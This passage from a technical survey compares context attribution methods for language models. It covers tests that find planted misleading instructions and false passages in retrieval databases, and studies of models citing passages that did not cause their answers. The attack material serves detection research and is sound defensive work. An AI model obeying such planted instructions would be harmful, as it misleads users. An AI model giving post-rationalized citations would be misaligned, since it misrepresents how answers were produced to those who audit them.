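The circularity objection applies to AT2's results on ablation tests. The comparison in *AttnTrace* is more independent, because its correct answers are passages that the researchers planted. The table shows the share of each method's top five passages that were correct and its seconds per response, for Llama 3.1 8B. In the first test, the researchers planted five copies of a misleading instruction in long documents, and in the second, they planted five false passages for each question in a search database.

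| Method | Planted instructions (MuSiQue) | Seconds | Planted false passages (HotpotQA) | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 6% | 8.8 | 33% | 1.6 |
| Leave-one-out | 17% | 192.1 | 27% | 27.1 |
| Shapley, 5 or 10 random orders | 68% | 455.9 | 75% | 145.5 |
| ContextCite, 500 ablations | 72% | 410.7 | 74% | 170.2 |
| TracLLM | 94% | 403.7 | 80% | 135.3 |
| Average attention | 77% | 2.1 | 75% | 0.8 |
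| AT2 | 87% | 2.6 | 66% | 1.5 |
| AttnTrace | 99% | 21.7 | 95% | 8.1 |

AT2 did better than average attention on all three datasets with planted instructions but worse on all three with planted false passages, in one case scoring 66% against 87% for average attention. Wang and colleagues suggest that the most useful heads differ between tasks, which would limit how well AT2's coefficients transfer.

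Leave-one-out did badly because the planted passages duplicated one another. The table also makes ContextCite look slower than it usually is, because the researchers ran it with 500 ablations so that it would use about as much computation as TracLLM. With 32 ablations, it would take roughly 26 seconds on the long documents.

AttnTrace, Wang and colleagues' own method, addresses the two weaknesses they found in average attention. It averages only the five tokens with the most attention in each passage, and it repeats the measurement on 30 random subsets, each with 40% of the passages, so that duplicates compete for attention less often. Together, the subsets contain about 12 times as much text as the full context, so AttnTrace takes about ten times as long as average attention. The test suits this design because it includes several planted passages with the same effect. AttnTrace's advantage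 could be smaller for ordinary answers that depend on only one or two sentences.

### What access each method needs

| What the method needs | Methods |
|---|---|
| Weights and gradients | Gradient norm, integrated gradients, AttnLRP, DeltaTrace |
| Attention weights | Average attention, AT2, AttnTrace |
| Log-probabilities of a given response | Leave-one-out, ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM, most Shapley methods |
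| Text only | TokenSHAP, CELL, a version of TracLLM |

Anyone who can download a model's weights can use all of these methods. But some newer models, such as Qwen3.5-9B, replace attention in some layers with a running memory that each token updates. These layers don't have a weight for each pair of tokens, so an attention method misses part of the model. DeltaTrace includes rules for passing credit back through this memory.

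A company that offers a model only through an interface usually withholds its gradients and attention weights. ContextCite and leave-one-out can still work if the interface computes the log-probability of text that the user supplies. An interface that returns log-probabilities only for newly generated text is not enough, because the model may write something different once a source is removed.

If the interface returns only text, generating new responses and comparing them still works, though it is slower. TracLLM's text-only version compares them by overlap in wording. It found 90% of the planted passages with GPT-4o-mini, while the standard version found 86% with Llama 3.1 8B.

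The alternative is to run the closed model's response through an open model. Wang and colleagues used Llama 3.1 8B to trace responses by GPT-5 and found 92% of the planted instructions, compared with 93% for Llama's own responses. *Tokengeist* does the same for conversations that GPT-4.1 had with users and tools. It can compute the scores with average attention, AT2 or AttnTrace, and these three methods ranked in the same order whether or not the scoring model had written the text.

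When Llama is used to compute attribution scores for a response from GPT-5, the scores describe how Llama would arrive at that response. Planted text that instructs a model to give a particular wrong answer is an easy case, because it probably affects both models in the same way. But if GPT-5 had learned a fact in training that Llama could only get from the context, Llama's scores would be high for a passage that GPT-5 may not have needed.

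## Citations and causes in answers drawn from retrieved documents

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages related to a question and puts them in the language model's prompt. The model can use those passages when it writes its answer, but it can also use knowledge stored in its weights.

There are three ways to attribute an answer to sources. In self-citation, the model writes markers such as "[2]" as it generates the answer. A second method searches for passages that support each statement after the answer is finished. A third, causal method, such as ContextCite, measures which passages affected the probability of the statement. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) point out in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* that matching passages to a finished answer can't reveal how the model produced it. Self-citation might reveal this, but it isn't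 guaranteed to.

### How citations are graded

Most citation grading measures whether the cited passages support the answer's statements. Citation recall is the share of statements supported by their cited passages, and citation precision is the share of citations that help support the statement they are attached to. Grading leaves out statements that don't need a citation, such as introductory phrases. A statement that needs a citation but has none gets a recall score of 0, as in the grading prompts of *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026).

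Suppose an answer makes four statements and the cited passages support three of them. Recall is then 0.75. If four of the answer's five citations are relevant, precision is 0.8. The usual summary of the two is the F1 score, which is 2 × 0.75 × 0.8 / (0.75 + 0.8), or about 0.77.

Gao and colleagues introduced ALCE, the best-known early citation benchmark, in 2023. It uses TRUE, an 11-billion-parameter model that judges whether one text entails another. Models of that period often omitted citations. Qi, Sarti and colleagues (2024) found in *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that, when prompted to cite, Llama 2 7B Chat left 62% of its sentences uncited and Zephyr 7B left 55%.

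Citations with high precision can also be of little use. In an example from Wallat and colleagues, a user asks how long Gabby was in a coma in *The Choice*. The model attaches five citations to the words "novel" and "the choice" but none to the answer, "three months".

### Citation quality in 2025 and 2026

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had 14 models search the web and write reports with links. They checked whether each link worked, then used a language model to judge whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the claim. The table shows five of the models.

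| Model | Link works | Page on topic | Claim supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

When the researchers let the models search more by raising the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links still worked and the pages were still on topic.

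These rates may be somewhat too low. The software assigns a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, though the citation may have been intended for only some of them. The judge also counts uncertain cases as unsupported.

Other benchmarks give different numbers. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), citation accuracy on the 2025 benchmark DeepResearch Bench ranged from 78% for OpenAI Deep Research to 94% for Claude with search. On DRACO, a 2026 set of tasks taken from real use of Perplexity, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The tasks and grading rules differ, so these figures don't show a trend.

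Research systems often consist of several agents that pass notes to one another, and citations can be lost at each handoff. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors in three open systems by comparing each agent's output with its input. They distinguished four kinds of error: the agent invented something, relied on uncited notes, dropped the citations, or kept too few of them. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports came from the agent that assembles the report. About 31% of that agent's errors were inventions, and the rest were citation mistakes.

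Agents that summarized one document at a time made far fewer errors. The automatic labels matched human ones for 76% of 50 sentences, so the percentages are rough. This method traces where support was lost but doesn't measure what influenced each agent.

### Post-rationalization

A citation can pass all these checks even if the cited passage did not influence the answer. Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful only if the cited passage was in the model's context, supports the statement, and had a causal effect on it.

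Post-rationalization occurs when a model answers from memory and then looks for a passage that agrees, perhaps just by matching words. A model that already knows the capital of Germany might cite a passage stating that it is Berlin. This citation would be correct but unfaithful, and it would look exactly like a faithful one. The model might also cite a passage about Berlin's nightlife, which would be both incorrect and unfaithful.

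They tested for this in Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained for RAG. The experiment had three steps:

1. The model answered a question from the Natural Questions dataset using five Wikipedia passages, and cited them.
2. The researchers took a short phrase that the model had cited, typically two to four tokens long, and appended it to a different passage.
3. The model answered again, and the researchers checked whether it now cited the altered passage.

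A phrase like "Emperor penguin" at the end of an unrelated text does not justify citing that text. The original phrase reappeared in 63% to 70% of the new answers. When the altered passage was random, the model cited it in 116 of 936 cases (12%). The rate was 57% for passages that the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

Command R+ cited an altered passage 57% of the time. Wallat and colleagues describe this as up to 57% of citations being post-rationalized, but the figure doesn't measure how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. The setup may also have encouraged post-rationalization, since the researchers prompted Command R+ to write the answer once without citations and then again with them.

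### A replication with a control

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B and added a control in which they planted nothing. In one case, the model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then appended "Heath Ledger plays the" to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary.

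The table compares the two experiments. The Qwen figures are ranges over four datasets with the control subtracted, and they count only citations attached to the matching statement.

| Where the phrase went | Command R+ | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| A random passage | 12% | 2.1% to 10.8% |
| A retrieved passage that the answer didn't cite | 57% | 2.9% to 14.8% |
| A passage cited for something else | 55% | 10.6% to 19.7% |

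The control matters most in the last row. Qwen cited the altered passage somewhere in its answer 79% to 90% of the time, but it cited the same passage 100% of the time without the planted phrase, because the researchers had picked passages already cited in the original answer. For uncited passages, the control rate is essentially zero, because removing the phrase restores the original prompt and, with no randomness in decoding, the original answer.

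Qwen's lower rates don't necessarily mean that it cites more faithfully. Khan and Bhuyan required exactly one citation per sentence, so a planted phrase had to displace the original citation. Command R+ could cite several passages for one phrase, so it could add a new citation and keep the original.

They also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same Qwen model, using reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers. Two were statistically indistinguishable from the original model in faithfulness, and the third, R-Search, was 3 points worse on one dataset. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about 7 points or more, and the agents read fixed passages instead of searching.

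Some of these citations could count as following instructions, because the prompt told the model to answer only from the passages and the altered passage contained words from the answer. The test also doesn't establish where the answer came from. The article about Ledger was still in the prompt, so Qwen may have read the answer there and attached the wrong citation number. But the test does show that a few matching words can change which passage the model cites without changing the answer, so the citation is poor evidence of what caused the answer.

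Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied what makes Llama 3.1 8B start a citation. They asked it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and supplied either a document containing the answer or an irrelevant one. They copied internal values from one run into the other and measured whether this made a citation more likely. Changing the values at the word "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or break the citation, even though the question was identical in both runs. The values at the answer token were not among the most important.

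Amplifying the relevant components by 20% restored more than 90% of missing citations and hardly affected the answers. Citing therefore seems to depend partly on matching names, and it seems possible to adjust it separately from answering. However, the irrelevant documents were about other subjects, so matching names was a good way to tell the documents apart. A document that mentions Uganda but not its capital would be a harder test.

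### MIRAGE: from answer tokens to documents

Qi and colleagues' method, MIRAGE, finds the answer tokens that depend on the retrieved passages, then traces each one to particular passages. It does not rely on the model's own citations.

For each answer token $y_i$, the model predicts the next token with the passages $c$ and without them. The question $q$ and the earlier part of the answer stay the same. The token's sensitivity is the KL divergence between the two predictions:

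$$m_i = \text{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid q, c, y_{<i}) \,\|\, p(\cdot \mid q, y_{<i})\big)$$

In the version that needs no labeled data, MIRAGE keeps tokens whose sensitivity is at least one standard deviation above the answer's average. It then asks why the model wrote $y_i$ instead of $y'_i$, the token it would have chosen without the passages. The score of context token $j$ is the size of a contrastive gradient:

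$$a_{ij} = \big\lVert \nabla_{e_j}\big(p(y_i) - p(y'_i)\big) \big\rVert_2$$

The model computes both probabilities from the full prompt, and $e_j$ is the token's embedding. In one example, the model writes "smaller" where it would otherwise have written "PC", and MIRAGE traces this to the word "few" in the first document. MIRAGE cites the passages that contain the highest-scoring tokens, such as the top 5%.

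This procedure supplies a foil automatically; finding one was a major obstacle in explaining benchmark failures. It takes two forward passes, plus a backward pass for each sensitive token. But the gradient norm has no sign, so a passage that favored the foil can also be cited. Because the threshold is relative to the answer's average, MIRAGE will often select some tokens even when the passages had little effect overall.

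The researchers compared MIRAGE with human labels on 1,144 short answers in five languages. It matched 83.4% of the labels, or 86.7% after they set the threshold using 142 labeled examples. TRUE matched 68.0%, or 84.2% when they first translated everything into English. The human labels record whether a passage supports the answer, so this test can't show which method is better at finding the passages that caused the model to give it.

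The longer answers had no human labels, and the entailment model TRUE served as the reference. MIRAGE's citations had an F1 of 45.6 for Zephyr, compared with 30.6 for self-citation. For Llama 2 the scores were 27.6 and 26.0, though MIRAGE's precision was lower (26.2 against 37.9). MIRAGE agreed with TRUE better than self-citation did, but not very closely. Part of the disagreement comes from the scoring rule, which gives zero to any sentence without a citation.

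One disagreement between attribution methods shows how hard it is to decide which is right. Zephyr wrote that entering a code on the keypad can prevent false alarms. A retrieved document explained that entering the code stops the siren after an accidental alarm. Self-citation and TRUE both cited this document, while MIRAGE cited nothing. Qi and colleagues count this as a success for MIRAGE because the document doesn't support the claim. But Zephyr may well have taken the keypad detail from that document and misstated it, in which case a causal method should have cited the document. Removing the document and measuring the probability of the sentence would help show whether Zephyr used it.

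### SelfCite and C2-Cite

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use removal tests to improve the citations that a model writes. A citation earns a high reward if removing the cited sentences $E$ from the context $C$ makes the statement $r$ less likely, and if keeping only those sentences preserves its probability. The reward adds these two effects:

$$\underbrace{\log p(r \mid C) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)}_{\text{probability drop}} + \underbrace{\log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C)}_{\text{probability hold}} = \log p(r \mid E) - \log p(r \mid C \setminus E)$$

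Suppose a statement has a probability of 0.6 with the full context, 0.1 without the cited sentences, and 0.5 with only those sentences. The drop is 1.79 and the hold is −0.18, and their sum, the reward, is 1.61. The full-context term cancels in the sum, so scoring a citation takes only two forward passes.

The simplest way to use the reward is to sample ten possible citations for each statement and keep the one with the highest reward. The researchers also trained the model to prefer the improved citations to its original ones, using 2,000 pairs of documents and questions. The improved citations tended to be longer, so the researchers padded the rejected ones with random nearby sentences. Without this step, the model learned to cite more text without improving its choice of text, and its F1 on HotpotQA was 60.5 instead of 71.5.

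The starting point was LongCite-8B, a version of Llama 3.1 8B that other researchers had trained to cite sentences. The table shows average citation F1 on LongBench-Cite, a set of five long-document tasks.

| System | Citation F1 |
|---|---|
| ContextCite, 32 ablations | 64.3 |
| ContextCite, 256 ablations | 68.9 |
| LongCite-8B | 73.8 |
| LongCite-8B, best of ten citations | 77.5 |
| LongCite-8B after preference training | 77.9 |
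| LongCite-8B with both | 79.1 |
| Claude Citations, a commercial service | 81.3 |

GPT-4o graded these citations for support. The gains show that a causal reward can improve support, but they don't measure how much more often the citations name the passages the model used. For the same reason, ContextCite's lower scores don't mean it is worse at finding causes. ContextCite also had to turn continuous scores into a list of citations, while SelfCite chose among candidates from a model trained to cite supporting text.

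Like leave-one-out, the reward undervalues duplicates. If two sentences state the same fact, a reader needs only one of them, but the reward is almost zero for citing one and high for citing both.

A citation marker such as "[2]" is normally a generic symbol with no connection to the second passage. *C2-Cite* (Yu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) replaces the marker's embedding with the average embedding of the passage's tokens, and trains the model to choose the marker whose passage best matches the model's internal state. With Llama 3 8B, the average citation F1 on ALCE, which is again a measure of support, was 53.2, compared with 50.3 for the best earlier method.

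### What readers and auditors need

Someone who wants to know whether a statement is true needs a passage that supports it. If a doctor asks about a drug interaction and the answer cites a reliable page that describes it, the doctor can check the claim whether or not the model used that page. An entailment check or a careful reading is the right way to test whether the page supports the claim, and a causal score adds little.

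An auditor who wants to know why a system gave a wrong answer needs to find what caused it, even if the cause doesn't support the answer, such as a misread passage or a planted instruction. Wallat and colleagues' definition of a faithful citation excludes such causes because it requires the cited text to support the answer as well as influence it.

The opposite case matters when people treat a citation as a record of how a decision was made. In *Cited but Not Consulted*, Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026) asked seven models to decide legal cases and name the authority they relied on. The researchers kept the facts the same and changed the authority, for instance by asking about the ban on torture in the European Convention on Human Rights instead of the right to private life. On cases from the European Court of Human Rights and the US Supreme Court, the verdict changed 30% to 77% of the time, depending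 on the model and the pair of authorities.

An unchanged verdict can be correct, because the same facts can violate both articles or neither. Some verdicts also changed for reasons unrelated to the law. In one set of European cases, rewording the question alone changed the verdict 14% to 23% of the time, while changing the article did so 31% to 59% of the time.

The lowest rates, 0% to 22%, came from a task in which the models chose the holding of a US precedent. For this task, the researchers changed only the name of the case, to "Doe v. Roe", so a model that based its choice on the surrounding text should have given the same answer.

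## When the model already knows what the passage says

Suppose a user asks whether `df.append()` works in version 1 of pandas, a Python library for handling tables. The prompt includes a documentation page that says it does, and the model answers yes. If the model learned this in training, deleting the page might lower the answer's probability only from 0.97 to 0.96. The page's leave-one-out score, which is the drop in the natural log of that probability, would then be 0.01, about the same as for a page about the weather. If the model had never learned the fact, the probability might fall from 0.97 to 0.10, and the documentation would score 2.27.

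A low score can therefore mean that a passage is irrelevant or that the model already knew what it says. Cohen-Wang and colleagues listed this as a limitation of ContextCite in 2024. The problem is probably common for general knowledge. *RARE* (2026), a benchmark for retrieval systems, compared GPT-5 Mini's accuracy with and without retrieved documents. Retrieval added 7 to 33 percentage points, depending on the domain. The gain was smallest on general Wikipedia questions, where the model's memory and the documents overlapped heavily.

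### Planting knowledge by fine-tuning

The pandas example comes from *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, a July 2026 study of this problem. Developers rarely publish their training data, so the researchers added the knowledge themselves. They fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B on one collection of cybersecurity texts and kept a second collection out of the training. When the models answered multiple-choice questions without any context, fine-tuning raised accuracy from 42.2% to 76.6% for Llama and from 53.8% to 96.8% for Qwen3-8B.

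For each of 1,987 questions, they retrieved three relevant passages from each collection and shuffled them. GPT-4o then smoothed the six passages into one document, with markers that preserved each passage's origin. The researchers applied ContextCite, AttriBoT, TracLLM and TokenShapley to these documents and judged the results with four new metrics:

- **Base-model context attribution score.** This measures how much the original model's accuracy depends on the top-scoring passages. Suppose the full context raises accuracy from 50% to 70%. If the top passages alone give 65%, they preserve 0.75 of the gain. If accuracy without them is 60%, removing them loses 0.5 of it. The score is the geometric mean of the two fractions, 0.61.
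- **Cross-model consistency.** This compares a method's ranking of the passages for the original model with its ranking for the fine-tuned one, and gives most weight to the top few places.
- **Attribution preservation score.** This is the harmonic mean of the first two metrics.
- **Source separation precision.** This is the share of passages whose origin a method identifies correctly. None of the four methods outputs an origin, so the researchers added rules that, roughly, label a passage as new to the model if it has a large share of the credit and as already known if it has a small one.

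The rankings before and after fine-tuning agreed poorly, with consistency between 0.34 and 0.56. Two random orderings of six passages would average about 0.33 on this metric, so the lowest results are hardly better than chance. Scores from ContextCite, AttriBoT and TracLLM, which all measure changes in the response's probability, fell after fine-tuning. TokenShapley's scores, which come from similarities between internal states, changed only slightly.

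No method could distinguish the two kinds of passage. The best source separation score was 0.52, where guessing would give 0.5. For the two smaller models, the researchers also tried every possible cut-off between "new" and "known", and the results stayed close to chance.

The new metrics also ranked the methods differently than probability-based tests did. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B, with the three highest-scoring passages counted as "top".

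| Method | LDS on HotpotQA | Dependence on top passages | Consistency | Preservation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextCite | 0.87 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| AttriBoT | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.38 |
| TracLLM | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| TokenShapley | 0.12 | 0.53 | 0.42 | 0.47 |

TokenShapley has by far the lowest LDS and the highest preservation score. The researchers conclude that probability-based tests are not enough when the model already knows the material. However, the LDS figures come from HotpotQA and the accuracy-based figures from the cybersecurity questions, so the different datasets may explain some of the difference in results. The accuracy-based figures may also be imprecise. For three of the four methods on Llama, the underlying fractions are all multiples of one eighth, which suggests few questions or heavily rounded accuracies.

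### Is a near-zero score a mistake?

The consistency metric assumes that a passage contributes as much after the model has learned its content as it did before. If "contributes" means "makes a difference to the output", this is false, because fine-tuning changed how much the passages mattered. Even a method that measured their effects perfectly should have produced different scores after fine-tuning. Some of the disagreement may also come from fine-tuning itself rather than from what the model learned. The researchers didn't fine-tune a comparison model on unrelated text, which would have shown how much any fine-tuning changes the rankings.

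The source separation test has a similar problem. It includes only questions that the fine-tuned model answers correctly without context and the original model gets wrong. The fine-tuned model doesn't need any of the six passages to answer these questions, so accurate removal scores could easily be near zero for passages from either collection. The paper also says the training data included the questions and answers. If so, the model may have memorized answers without learning much from the passages. The chance-level result is good evidence that these scores don't identify where a passage came from, but it doesn't show that they mismeasure the passage's effect.

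Fine-tuning is also only a stand-in for pre-training, as the researchers acknowledge. A well-known fact may appear thousands of times in pre-training data, in many different wordings, whereas these models made three passes over a small collection. A passage could therefore override fine-tuned knowledge more or less easily than knowledge from pre-training.

The near-zero score is a failure if attribution is supposed to identify evidence, because the documentation page states the answer and a model without the fact in its weights would have needed the page. The study distinguishes the effect of a passage's text from the role of the knowledge it contains, and calls for methods that credit the passage for that knowledge.

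Even on the causal reading, a near-zero score doesn't prove that the model didn't use the page. The page and the model's memory can hide each other's effect, as two passages that state the same fact do. The model may have copied the answer from the page and used its memory only after the researcher deleted the page.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) discusses such redundant causes inside neural networks and recommends adding a suspected cause as well as removing it. That helps less here, because adding the page to an empty prompt also changes little when the model knows the fact. Another test is to edit the page to say that the command doesn't work and check whether the answer changes to match. But this creates a conflict between page and memory that wasn't in the original prompt, and the result may depend on incidental details. *Memory vs. Context?* (Fouilhé, Asher and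 Muller, 2026) gave 31 models false statements, such as that London is the capital of Poland, and then asked for the fact. Changing only the wording of the question shifted the rate of answers from memory by up to 95 percentage points.

Which reading is right depends on what the scores are for:

- **Diagnosing an error or finding an injected instruction** requires the causal reading. Prior knowledge is less of a problem here, since the model usually wouldn't have given the bad answer without the text that caused it.
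- **Shortening a prompt** requires only the causal reading if the aim is to get the same answer with less text. If someone will check the answer later, deleting low-scoring passages could remove the evidence they need.
- **Choosing citations** requires the evidence reading. Under SelfCite's reward, citing the correct page in the pandas example would earn only about 0.01.
- **Predicting what happens when a document changes** requires a causal test, but one that edits the passage. An airline's chatbot might know the old refund policy from training and still follow a new one in its prompt, so the effect of deleting the policy says little about the effect of updating it.

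### Comparing with a run without context

The simplest way to find out whether the model already knew the answer is to ask the question with no passages at all. Combined with a check of whether the passage supports the answer, this helps explain a near-zero removal score:

| Answer without any context | Passage supports it? | Likely reason for the low score |
|---|---|---|
| Still probable | Yes | The model already knew the fact |
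| Improbable | Yes | Another passage supplies the same fact |
| Either | No | The passage is irrelevant |

Yeh and Li (2026), in *How Retrieved Context Shapes Internal Representations in RAG*, used such runs to sort questions by whether a model could answer them alone. When it could, relevant documents made the answer more probable but changed the model's internal state relatively little, so Yeh and Li describe these documents as mainly confirming what the model knew.

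Irrelevant documents had a much larger effect. The chat version of Gemma3-27B declined to answer 97.6% of the time when the prompt contained a random document, even though it had answered the same trivia questions correctly without one. The base version, which had not been trained to act as an assistant, declined 3.8% of the time and answered correctly 89.4% of the time.

Removing a passage can affect the answer even when the model learned the fact in training. If a test deletes the only relevant passage and leaves several irrelevant ones, the model may decline to answer, and the original answer becomes much less probable. The passage then gets a high score because it led the model to answer, even though it added no information the model lacked.

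Instructions can have the same effect. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) tested a model that answered 83.7% of questions correctly with no context, about six points better than with retrieved passages. When the researchers supplied only true but off-topic passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs. They had told it to answer only from the context, but had to change that instruction for the run without context. Comparing results with and without context therefore measures the combined effect of the instruction and the passages.

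### Predicting the origin from internal states

Other researchers train a probe, a small classifier that reads a model's activations, to predict whether an answer came from the context or the weights. *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source* (2024), an early example, used prompts that contradicted what the model had learned. An answer counted as coming from the context if it repeated the prompt's false statement, and from the weights if it matched what the model had learned.

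In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) object that such prompts confuse the origin of an answer with the way a model resolves a conflict. They built examples in which only one source was available. They took names from Wikipedia passages and tested whether the model could recall each name without the passage. They removed the names it could recall from the passages, so that it had to answer from memory, and left in the names it couldn't. Then they had the model complete a sentence with each name and recorded its internal state.

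On three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, the best probes reached an F1 of 0.95 to 0.96. Classifiers that saw only the text of the passages reached about 0.65 to 0.67, so differences in wording explain some of the result but not most of it. On the older type of conflicting prompt, a simpler linear probe scored 0.77 to 0.81, compared with 0.64 to 0.76 for the 2024 probe. The linear probe was 92% to more than 99% accurate on two other sets of questions.

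The probe may partly detect whether the name the model is about to write appears in the prompt, rather than where the answer came from. In the training examples, the answer appears in the prompt exactly when the label is "context", so a probe could do well using this cue alone. Classifiers given only the passage can't use it, because they have no information about which name is the answer. Brink and colleagues tested for this by placing the correct answer in an unrelated passage. The linear probe's score fell to 0.724, and a more complex probe's fell to 0.541, close to chance. The linear probe seems to detect more than a repeated name, but far less reliably than the headline figures suggest.

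The pandas example is a harder case because the page and the model's memory both contain the answer. In such cases, the probe labeled 87.1% of answers as coming from the context. This could mean that models tend to take an answer from the context when it is available, or that the probe responds to whether the answer is in the prompt. No one knows the true origin of these answers, so the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

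Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *Context or Knowledge*, met the same ambiguity when they asked models where an answer came from. A model that answered "Paris" reported using the document if the document supported the answer, and its own knowledge if the document was irrelevant. The report never changed when they deleted the document after the model had answered. It changed in every eligible case when they copied in the internal values another run had stored while processing the same question and answer. The report therefore depends on a trace left by the answering process, but that trace may show only that evidence was available, not that the model used it.

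In *The Attribution Blind Spot*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) use passages that models probably saw in pre-training, instead of using fine-tuning as a stand-in. They compare a model's internal state with and without a Wikipedia passage to predict whether the passage is old enough to have been in the training data. Across nine models, the area under the ROC curve was 0.71 to 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Methods based on the probability of the passage's text reached at most 0.60.

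Because the unseen passages were all newer, some of this success may come from differences in subject matter. Matching passages by topic changed the results by less than 0.06 for the three models tested, but on another benchmark, MIMIR, the method did no better than chance. Even a perfect prediction would show only that the model had seen the passage before, and as Yu and colleagues point out, a model can still take its answer from a passage in its context that it also saw in training.

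## Tracing an answer back through generated reasoning

A passage can also get a low score because the model has already copied the relevant information into its own reasoning. Reasoning models write a trace, often thousands of tokens long, before they answer. When the answer begins, most of the useful information is in the last few steps of the trace, so those steps get most of the credit. The prompt had its effect earlier, while the model was writing the trace.

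Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot for a refund. The prompt contains the refund policy (p1) and the customer's message (p2). The model writes one reasoning step (g) concluding that the order qualifies, then offers the refund. The table gives made-up shares of direct influence.

| Text to explain | Policy, p1 | Message, p2 | Reasoning step, g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning step, g | 0.8 | 0.2 | |
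| Answer | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The direct scores for the answer favor the message over the policy, by 0.3 to 0.1. But the reasoning step came mostly from the policy. If its 0.6 goes back to its own sources, the order reverses:

$$p_1: 0.1 + 0.6 \times 0.8 = 0.58 \qquad p_2: 0.3 + 0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.42$$

Leaving g out of the ranking wouldn't fix the problem, because the message would still rank above the policy. Removal tests can fail in the same way. If someone deletes the policy but keeps the reasoning step, the answer's probability may hardly change, because the step already contains the conclusion. This test correctly measures the policy's effect once the reasoning exists, but it doesn't show why the chatbot offered a refund.

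*Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports this in Qwen3 8B. The model had to follow a chain of variable assignments scattered through a text, and the researchers used AttnLRP to explain its answer. When the model reasoned first, the reasoning received about 80% of the credit, rising to more than 90% as the trace grew longer. The share of relevant input tokens that ranked in the top tenth of the input fell from 26% without reasoning to less than 10% with it. This ranking left out the model's own tokens, so the order of the input tokens had also become worse, as in the refund example. These figures come from a single example.

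In the tests of AT2 on a reasoning model, parts of the generated reasoning could receive credit, but the tests did not trace that credit back to the prompt.

### CAGE: summing over every path

Walker and Ewetz introduced CAGE (Context Attribution via Graph Explanations) in December 2025 to do this calculation for a whole response. It usually treats each sentence as one unit, and it works with any method that can score one sentence's influence on another. The procedure has four steps:

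1. Score the influence of every earlier sentence, whether from the prompt or the response, on each sentence of the response. Put the scores in a table with one row per sentence to explain.
2. Replace negative scores with zero.
3. Divide each row by its total, so that it sums to 1.
4. Add up the influence along every path from each prompt sentence to the target.

For the refund example, with rows and columns in the order p1, p2, g and answer, the table after step 3 is

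$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.2 & 0 & 0 \\ 0.1 & 0.3 & 0.6 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

The first two rows are zero because the model didn't write the prompt. $A$ contains the direct influences, $A^2$ the influences that pass through one intermediate sentence, $A^3$ those that pass through two, and so on. Here the last row of $A^2$ is (0.48, 0.12, 0, 0), and $A^3$ is zero. A sentence can only influence later ones, so the powers always reach zero eventually, and their sum has a closed form:

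$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = A(I - A)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The last row of $Y$ is (0.58, 0.42, 0.6, 0), and its first two entries are the traced scores. For a target of several sentences, CAGE adds their rows together.

The traced scores are also probabilities. Consider a random walk that starts at the answer and moves back from each sentence to one of its sources, chosen at random according to the shares in that sentence's row, until it reaches the prompt. A prompt sentence's score is the chance that the walk ends there, so the prompt's scores for one target sentence add up to 1.

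Walker and Ewetz applied five attribution methods, with and without tracing, to Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows results for Qwen 3 8B. The first two columns of figures give the area under the deletion curve for multi-step questions (lower is better), and the last two give coverage of the genuine sentences in math problems (higher is better).

| Method | Deletion, direct | Deletion, traced | Coverage, direct | Coverage, traced |
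|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replace one sentence, log-probability | 0.305 | 0.230 | 0.230 | 0.425 |
| Replace one sentence, KL divergence | 0.249 | 0.236 | 0.423 | 0.446 |
| ReAGent | 0.307 | 0.233 | 0.250 | 0.436 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.395 | 0.361 | 0.582 | 0.580 |
| Attention × integrated gradients | 0.383 | 0.369 | 0.406 | 0.399 |

Tracing improved all 120 deletion results across all models and datasets. The average gain was 11% to 16%, depending on the group of tests, and the largest was 37%. Coverage improved in 17 of 20 comparisons, by 40% on average and by 134% at most. The base method still matters a great deal. On these questions, direct scores based on KL divergence did almost as well as traced scores based on log-probability.

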